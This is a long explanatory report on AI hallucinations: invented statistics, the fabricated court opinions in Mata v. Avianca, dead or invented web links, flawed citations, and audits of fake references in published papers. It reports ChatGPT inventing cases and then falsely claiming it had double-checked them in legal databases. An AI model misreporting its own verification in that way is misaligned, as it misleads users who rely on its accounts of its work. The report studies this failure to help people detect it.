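|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| The same conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

A rate of 34% is impossible with ten complete answers, as is 14% with five. The percentages must therefore be based on smaller units, probably the 56 growth rates in each table (seven countries over eight years). Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest when ChatGPT had the publication, but all five prompts were in a single conversation, so one early mistake could have carried over into the later answers.

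Giving a chatbot access to the web did not guarantee the right figure either. In June 2025 the authors of Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) asked several chatbots for the UK's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. Some of the answers were:

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
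| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Perplexity gave different figures every time, while Claude found the right sources but did not answer. ChatGPT's only errors were in the first two quarters, each by 0.1 points. The ONS had revised its figures for those quarters between 2018 and 2025, and at least two of its web pages showed different values, so ChatGPT may have given superseded official figures rather than invented ones. The test covered a single question with only a few attempts per chatbot, and the products have changed considerably since.

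The problem extends beyond GDP. Erika Tyagi, Kristin Blagg and Emily Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, tested models on questions about education and employment data. According to a summary by Giving Compass, the models explained concepts well, but their answers were much worse when a question required a specific figure, such as the enrolment at a particular school.

### DataGemma and stored values

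One remedy is to take the number from a database instead of the model's memory. Google built an early version in September 2024 with DataGemma, a set of open models connected to Data Commons, its collection of public statistics. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs.

In the first, called retrieval interleaved generation, the researchers trained the model to write a short question next to each statistic it generates. For example, if it writes that renewables supply 15% of the world's energy, it also writes a question about the renewable share of world energy consumption. A program converts the question into a database query, fetches the stored value and displays it beside the model's number so the user can compare the two.

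| Result | 7-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Values compared | 366 | 114 |

The value retrieved from Data Commons was much more likely to be correct, but it was still wrong about four times in ten, most often because Data Commons returned a related statistic instead of the one that belonged in the sentence. A wrong value may be more convincing when it appears beside a real source.

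Coverage was the other limitation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that only 23–24% of the model's questions received a response. The counts in their tables imply higher shares, 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, possibly because the tables cover a different set of questions. Data Commons often lacked the relevant dataset, and its coverage was much better for the United States than for other countries.

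The second design, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches the relevant tables before the model answers. About 99% of the figures in the answers then matched the tables. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered without the tables, it gave 28 figures, and 39% of them were accurate. But only 24–29% of the retrieval-augmented answers used figures from Data Commons, and about a quarter of the conclusions drawn from those figures were wrong or unsupported. The test had only 101 questions, and the project's own team did much of the grading.

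Google has since made the database available to other models. In September 2025 it released a Data Commons server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) describes it as a standard way for AI agents to query the data, so developers no longer need a specially trained model like DataGemma. A hosted version followed in February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

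In a US government pilot, ChatGPT and Gemini initially answered 0% of questions about federal spending data correctly and 2.1% of questions about a public health dataset, according to the news site FedScoop. With MCP servers connecting models to the data, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. The published chart of the improvement on the health data is for Claude Sonnet 4, so the initial and final figures may come from different models.

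### A real number from the wrong series

The IMF's system, also called StatGPT, uses a language model only to turn the user's request into a database query. Tebrake and colleagues conclude that it returns the exact published figure "every time". This rules out invented numbers, but the query can still retrieve the wrong data. Data Stewards' *Research radar StatGPT and the fourth wave of open data* points out that a system with poor descriptions of its data might treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

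Necula (2026) measured this type of error in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for 30 tasks, with three runs of each. Every task named the dataset. In some conditions the model also received a description of the dataset's codes and units, and in some it had up to three attempts to write a working program. An answer counted as correct only if its values, unit, layout and choice of data were all right.

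| What the model had | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The task and a description of the data | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, with three attempts and error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The same, with three attempts but no error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description reduced the number of answers that used the wrong data, such as the wrong age group or measure, from 39 of 90 to four. Extra attempts helped just as much without error messages, because an error message shows why a program crashed but not whether it used the right statistic. Even in the best conditions, at least a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without warning.

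The programs worked with real Eurostat data, so most of these errors were not fabricated figures. Some were only mistakes of layout or labelling. In an earlier run, Necula had not told the model how to label rankings or write units. The score with error messages was 23.4 points lower in that run, even though many of the rejected answers contained the right numbers.

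## Requests for documents: the invented court opinions in Mata v. Avianca

When a user requests a document that a model lacks, the model can invent pages of text, not just a single number as it might for a missing statistic. In the best-known example, the injury case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers gave a federal court six opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs the events, partly from a lawyer's chat history with ChatGPT. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty that sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. He normally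 worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he believed was a "super search engine".

### From an argument to full opinions

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The response cited no cases. It described the relevant law in general terms, stated that the answer depends on the country, and concluded that bankruptcy does pause the limit.

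Schwartz then asked for case law in support, for "specific holdings in federal cases" and for "more cases". According to Castel, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) describe the replies in *Memorandum of Law*, a filing in defence of Schwartz and his firm. The first request for case law produced three examples, each with a citation, a summary and long, favourable quotations. When Schwartz asked to see one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, ChatGPT began with "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt from the opinion. Schwartz worded all these requests as if supporting cases existed, without inviting the answer that there were none.

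Schwartz cited the cases in a brief of 1 March 2023, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. In April the court ordered LoDuca to provide copies of nine decisions. Schwartz printed two from his usual database and went back to ChatGPT for six others. The ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, was an invented case cited in the invented *Varghese* opinion. LoDuca said in his affidavit that he could not locate it, although ChatGPT had written an excerpt from it too.

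The six documents had captions, docket numbers and the names of judges. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, noticed that the first five attachments were scanned screenshots with a ChatGPT interface button still visible. On 27 May 2023, Willison tried to get ChatGPT to expand the *Varghese* citation into a full description and found it surprisingly difficult. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic summary and sometimes an apology for finding no information. The product may have changed since March, but the test also shows that a single refusal or fluent answer does not reliably predict the next response.

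A similar problem can arise when a user asks about material that exists but never reached the model, such as a file that failed to upload. The model again has no text to work from, and its reply should make that clear. Usman's question about the missing replies to a viral post was one such request.

### What gave the opinions away

The identifiers in the opinions had the right format but belonged to other cases. Castel gives these details for the three opinions that supposedly came from federal courts:

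| Invented opinion | Case with that docket number | Case at that page of the law reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* | *J.D. v. Azar* |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* | *Vitale v. First Fidelity* | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | *Cummins-Allison v. Kappos* | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* |

*Petersen* also had a number from the LexisNexis database, which led to a Michigan case, so its three identifiers pointed to three unrelated cases.

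The opinions did not make sense either. *Varghese* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the text stops before a conclusion. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to a real crash on a domestic route, and refers to a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy for which there is no public record. *Petersen* confuses Washington, D.C., with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

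These errors are easy to see when listed together, but two of the three judges named in *Varghese* do sit on the court to which the opinion was attributed. Maulsby and colleagues argue that the third, from another court, had an asterisk by his name that could suggest he was a visiting judge. A reader who checked only the names and the layout might well have accepted the opinion as real.

*Varghese* also cites other cases, and Castel lists twelve with problems. Six do not exist as cited. The other six are real cases with the correct names and citations, but they lack the quoted words or do not support the point. Two of the nonexistent ones resemble chimeric references:

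| Case name | Real decision | Citation in *Varghese* |
|---|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* | 516 U.S. 217 (1996) | 516 F.3d 1237 (2008) |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC* | 330 F.3d 111 (2003) | 330 B.R. 466 (2005) |

A legal citation gives the volume number, then the abbreviated name of the series of law reports, then the page number. Both citations match a real decision in name and volume, but not in series, page or year. A checker that compared only case names would have accepted both.

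### The penalty

On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata, and to send each fake opinion, with a letter, to the judge ChatGPT had named as its author. He did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal work. To impose sanctions on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith, and he based that finding largely on how the lawyers responded to the warnings. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. To get more time, LoDuca falsely told the court that he was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases.

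### Asking the model to confirm its own case

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for the source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and wrote that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the other cases.

The timing of this confirmation is uncertain. Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023), from May, implies that the replies had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth. The memorandum by Maulsby and colleagues contains both versions, and Castel treated the changing story as further evidence of bad faith. If the June version is correct, the confirmation came after the request for copies and played no part in the decision to file them.

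Willison objects that ChatGPT had no means of double-checking. It claimed to have done so because people often reply that way when asked whether they are sure. The same parameters produced both the citation and the confirmation, so if they make an invented case probable enough for the model to write, they are likely to make "yes" probable too. Earlier answers also stay in the conversation, which favors a "yes" because it agrees with them.

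An invented example shows how little a "yes" can add. Suppose half of a model's references are fabricated, and it confirms 95% of the real ones and 70% of the fabricated ones. The chance that a reference is real after a "yes" is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

or 58%, compared with 50% before the user asked. A "no" is more useful, since it lowers the chance to 14%.

### Who wrote it?

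Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether better questions could get better answers from the same model. One of the researchers was Adam Kalai, whose dissertation chatbots later gave false titles for. The researchers picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked each of six models for five existing titles per topic, for 1,000 titles per model. They searched for each exact title on Bing and counted it as hallucinated if there were no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing labels on at least 99.

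The share of hallucinated titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference existed. The model answered ten times, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes". There were three wordings, two of which mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference.
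- **Indirect questions** asked who the authors were, in three separate sessions. The model then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped, from 0% to 100%, and the score was the average. If two lists match and the third has no names in common with them, the three pairs score 100%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 33%.

The idea comes from police interviews. Witnesses who invent a story can all answer "yes" to the same question, but they are less likely to agree on details if detectives question them separately. Likewise, a model should list the same authors each time if it has memorized a paper, but may list different ones if it is guessing.

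For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question separated real titles from hallucinated ones better than any direct question. For GPT-4, the indirect question and the best direct one worked about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887. Combining the scores worked best for every model, but no method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

The GPT-4 result is consistent with the advice against asking a model to confirm its own reference. The researchers collected ten answers to each direct question and ranked the titles by the share of "yes" answers. A user who asks once, in the conversation where the model has just given the reference, gets much less information. Even with ten answers, GPT-4 gave the wrong order for about one in nine pairs of a real and a hallucinated title.

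The indirect question was less reliable for invented titles that resembled real ones. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman each time, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Consistent answers therefore show only that the model associates certain names with a title, and the work may not exist. The method can also reject a real paper if the model can reproduce its title but not its authors.

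Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and note that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. They mainly wanted to know whether the models had any internal signal that a reference was false, and the larger models evidently did. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores do not show how well a leading model of late 2026 would recognise its own inventions. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and his colleagues later tried on newer models also relies on consistency, but they tested it on short factual questions rather than references.

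### More than 2,300 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

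Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough for inclusion, though in some listed decisions the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but the database also includes false quotations, misrepresented cases and other invented material. One entry from April 2023, two months before the *Mata* ruling, concerns a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

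The database's total counts cases, so *Mata* adds only one to it, although its entry lists ten fabricated authorities. The database also omits any fake citation that a court did not notice or discuss, and Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. It leaves out similar failures outside the courts, such as the consultancy report described in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026). Because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, the total cannot be converted into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

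Most of the decisions in the database involve self-represented people, not lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but the latest figures may be incomplete. The quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, although the database had only 712 at the end of December. If the quarters refer to decision dates, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and the recent quarters could grow in the same way.

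## Models with web search: do the cited pages exist?

Web search should prevent many invented references, because a model that has just found a page can copy its address instead of composing one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested this by checking the web addresses that systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied for two sets of questions:

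- DRBench has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The researchers analysed existing answers from eight search-augmented models and two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report.
- ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. The researchers put these to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

All of these systems date from 2024 or 2025.

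### Dead links and links that never worked

A program first requests each address and counts it as non-resolving if the server returns an error or does not respond. The exception is error 403 ("forbidden"), which many academic publishers send to automated visitors even when the page exists.

The program then looks up each address that doesn't resolve in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the address is "stale". If there is no copy, the page probably never existed, and Rao and colleagues call the address "hallucinated".

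Gaps in the archive make the hallucination rate too high, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it looks the same as an invented one. The researchers acknowledge this but describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, since other errors make the rates too low. For instance, some sites return an ordinary page with the success code 200 for any address, so an invented address on one of them would count as working. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random non-existent addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned code 200.

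Excluding 403 errors could also hide some invented addresses. Rao and colleagues reopened 383 such addresses in a browser and judged 99.7% of them "not dead". But 84% led to a paywall or a block page, which shows only that the site works. An invented address at the same publisher could give the same result.

To see how these errors combine, suppose a model gives 1,000 addresses, of which 60 are invented and another 60 belong to real pages that have since disappeared. If 20 of the invented addresses return an ordinary page, the program finds 100 dead links, 40 invented and 60 real. If the archive has copies of 48 of the missing pages, the program labels the remaining 52 addresses hallucinated. The measured rate is then 5.2%, but the true rate is 6.0%. If all 60 invented addresses had returned errors, the measured rate would have been 7.2%. The published rates could therefore be too high or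 too low.

### One agent accounts for the gap

On DRBench, 3% to 13% of each system's addresses were hallucinated and 5% to 18% did not resolve.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
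| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

When the researchers pooled the addresses, the two deep research agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the agents' pooled rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the pooled rate for the search-augmented models.

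Google's agent hallucinated nearly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend addresses from several pages and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

The number of hallucinated links per report may matter more to a reader than the rate. Google's agent averaged about 113 links per report, about 15 of them hallucinated. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two were hallucinated.

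The four OpenAI search-augmented models produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. Real search results usually include some pages that have since gone offline, so the lack of archived copies suggests that these models generated some addresses from memory.

More recent evidence from everyday use shows lower rates. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied the same categories to chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and to answers from newer models. They classified 1–2% of the cited addresses as hallucinated. Some of these had appeared in the search results, and a search engine is unlikely to list a page that never existed, so at least some were probably real pages missing from the archive.

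### Academic fields and longer lists

For ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues report how many addresses did not resolve in each field:

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Business | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| All fields | 9.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% | 8.2% |

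Theology had the highest overall rate and business the lowest. The gap between fields could be larger within a single model. Claude's rate, for example, was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. The researchers suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often as guidelines change.

These figures are a poor measure of how often models invent web addresses. The researchers took the ExpertQA addresses from the search tools' records instead of the written answers, so the totals can include pages that the model never cited. A dead link in those records is more likely to come from an outdated search index than from a model making up an address.

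Longer source lists were not more reliable. Gemini gave the fewest addresses per question (10.7) and had the lowest non-resolving rate. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 and Claude 28.3, and their rates were about twice Gemini's. GPT-5.1's rate of 8.5% counts all its Reddit links as working, because Reddit blocks bulk checks. Excluding those links, which made up 18% of its total, raises the rate to 10.4%.

This comparison covers only three models, which differ in other ways besides how many sources they list. It gives no reason to trust a long list more than a short one, but it cannot show that asking the same model for more sources makes each source worse.

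### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a short program that a model can call while it works. The correction loop has four steps:

1. The model searches the web and drafts an answer with addresses.
2. It sends the addresses to urlhealth, which requests each page. If the server returns error 404 ("not found"), urlhealth checks the Wayback Machine.
3. The program labels each address live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown.
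4. The model corrects the flagged addresses and can check the new ones in another round.

Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links in the same turn. Gemini had to check its links in a separate turn because Google's interface did not allow both tools at once. The researchers tested the loop on 435 ExpertQA questions. In the table, "unknown" is a share of all the addresses each model proposed.

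| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

GPT-5.1's starting rate is nearly twice the model's 8.5% rate on the full set of questions, which is puzzling because urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as broken. The two counts may cover different sets of addresses, so the low final rates are more informative than the size of the fall.

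The loop works only if the model acts on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 hallucinated addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were not live.

The unknown addresses, which include pages behind bot blocks and servers that did not respond, are a bigger limitation. When the researchers opened 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in a browser, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a block page or paywall, and 11% were dead. If 11% of GPT-5.1's unknown addresses were also dead, the dead ones would make up about 2.2% of its total, more than three times the 0.6% that the tool confirmed as broken.

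The tool also checks only whether a page exists. A model could replace a dead link with a working page unrelated to the claim, and urlhealth would label it live.

### Does the page support the claim?

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search on questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Another model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation. Except in programming, the prompts required a citation for every factual claim.

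An automated judge then took up to five claims from each answer, found the cited sources and read their full text, including PDFs. It checked whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that this set of short factual questions covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but according to the paper, the answers to the questions should not change over time.

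The researchers report the share of claims that failed each check, and the share that failed at least one. Subtracting the reference failures from the claims with any failure gives the share with a correct reference but unsupported content. For the questions about research papers, the results were:

| Model | Search | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
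| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search eliminated most reference failures for both models. It also halved Opus 4.5's share of unsupported claims with a correct reference, but barely changed GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often available only as PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. A model may therefore support its claims better by choosing sources that are easier for it to read, even if a specialist would prefer the original paper.

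The judge failed a reference if any detail in it was wrong, so these failures include metadata errors. It also failed any claim that the source supported only in part. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Search did not help on legal questions, where the share of GPT-5.2's claims with any failure rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

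*Cited but Not Verified* shows a similar gap between working links and supported claims. Across the 11 leading models tested, 94–100% of the links worked and 81–96% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of the claims passed the factual check. Support also fell as the researchers allowed more searching. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, these figures fell to 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked.

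The judge, another language model, also failed claims when it was uncertain, so a failed claim was not necessarily false or unsupported. The researchers suggest that a model that has collected many sources is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one.

Extra searching helps when the task is to find one particular page. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) asked agents for the address of a specific item on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When Gemini 3 Flash was allowed up to ten tool calls instead of one, its correct answers rose from 22.2% to 67.0%, and invented addresses fell from 20.8% to 6.5%. With the ten-call limit, 26.2% of its answers pointed to a real but wrong item, which a link checker would accept.

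Amani and colleagues studied donated chats and newer answers, and found that only 30–46% of all claims were supported by the citation immediately after them. Other cited pages supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages the model had retrieved but not cited. That information came from a real source, but the reader would not know which one to check. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the model had retrieved, and these were less accurate on average.

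### The right paper with the wrong details

Models with web search also still get many bibliographic details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with access to search, to write references for 931 papers in BibTeX, a structured reference format. Each prompt gave the paper's title and at least its first author.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing. Another 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to another paper or version.

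| Papers | Fields correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

The models ran a search for 97.4% of the entries, so the problem with recent papers was not simply a failure to search. Rao and Callison-Burch think a model often finds the right paper and then writes some details from memory instead of copying them. Their error counts fit this explanation. Of the 1,372 flawed entries, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and just 14 appeared to describe a different paper.

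The researchers then gave the models access to clibib, a program that retrieves records from bibliographic databases. When GPT-5 and Claude could call it during their search, their field accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. In a second design, each model finished its entry, then was given the separately fetched record and asked to revise. This raised accuracy across all three models from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

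The second design had an advantage, though, because its program looked up each paper with a web address or DOI from the benchmark's own data, while the models in the first design had to find the identifier themselves. A user who knows only the title and author might see a smaller improvement.

### Why closed-book rates are not comparable

A hallucinated web address is different from a fabricated reference. If a model cites Okafor's real article on shade trees but gets one character of the link wrong, the address may count as hallucinated although the article exists. A model could also cite the nonexistent article by Hallam and Reyes and link to a journal's home page, in which case the address works but the reference is fabricated. A 5% rate of hallucinated addresses with search and a 50% closed-book rate of fabricated references therefore don't show that search prevents nine out of ten fabrications.

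The tasks also differ. Most closed-book tests require the model to cite a fixed number of scholarly works, while a model answering a DRBench question can cite news reports, company pages or anything else it finds. The BibTeX test names the paper in advance, so the model has little chance to invent one.

A chatbot with web search may still answer without searching. When Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of them and GPT-5.3 on 140.

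Fan and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison because the models, starting questions and judge stayed the same. Turning on search reduced reference failures on the research questions by 77% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Opus 4.5. Those failures include wrong details in references to real papers, so the reduction in fabricated references alone could be larger or smaller.

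## Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references also appear in published papers, where other researchers can find and copy them. Two teams released large audits of the problem in May 2026. Both checked papers from PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical articles, but the fabrication rates they reported for those papers differ about twentyfold.

### 4,046 references in medical papers

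Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the biomedical test of 26 models, published the first audit with four colleagues as a letter to *The Lancet*. Their dataset contained 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each record, and excluded the other 23%.

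CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how their program worked:

1. It retrieved the record for each identifier from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. It put the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
3. It searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A work that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the work existed under a different identifier, the program recorded a reference error.

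The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share had grown to one in 458 by 2025, and among papers from early 2026 (up to 18 February) it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 references checked, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists.

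The program's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be genuine. The researchers did not estimate how many fabrications they missed, as Practical Neurology points out, and the number could be large. PubMed assigns identifiers only to works in its index, so an invented work should not have one. The audit could count an invented reference only if it carried an identifier that belonged to another work. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers or the archive add most of these identifiers by loose automatic matching. If so, the most obvious fabrications may be among the references the researchers excluded.

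### An increase over the old error rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. (This is a different Zhao from the one who tested year windows and other constraints.) The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central.

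The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

The researchers counted as hallucinated only the rise since late 2022 in the share of references that failed to match. Some references had always failed to match, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, and their share had been fairly stable until then. If 1.0% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% fail now, then 1,400 of every 100,000 references fail, and the method counts 400 of those as hallucinated without identifying which ones.

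| Collection | Estimated share hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
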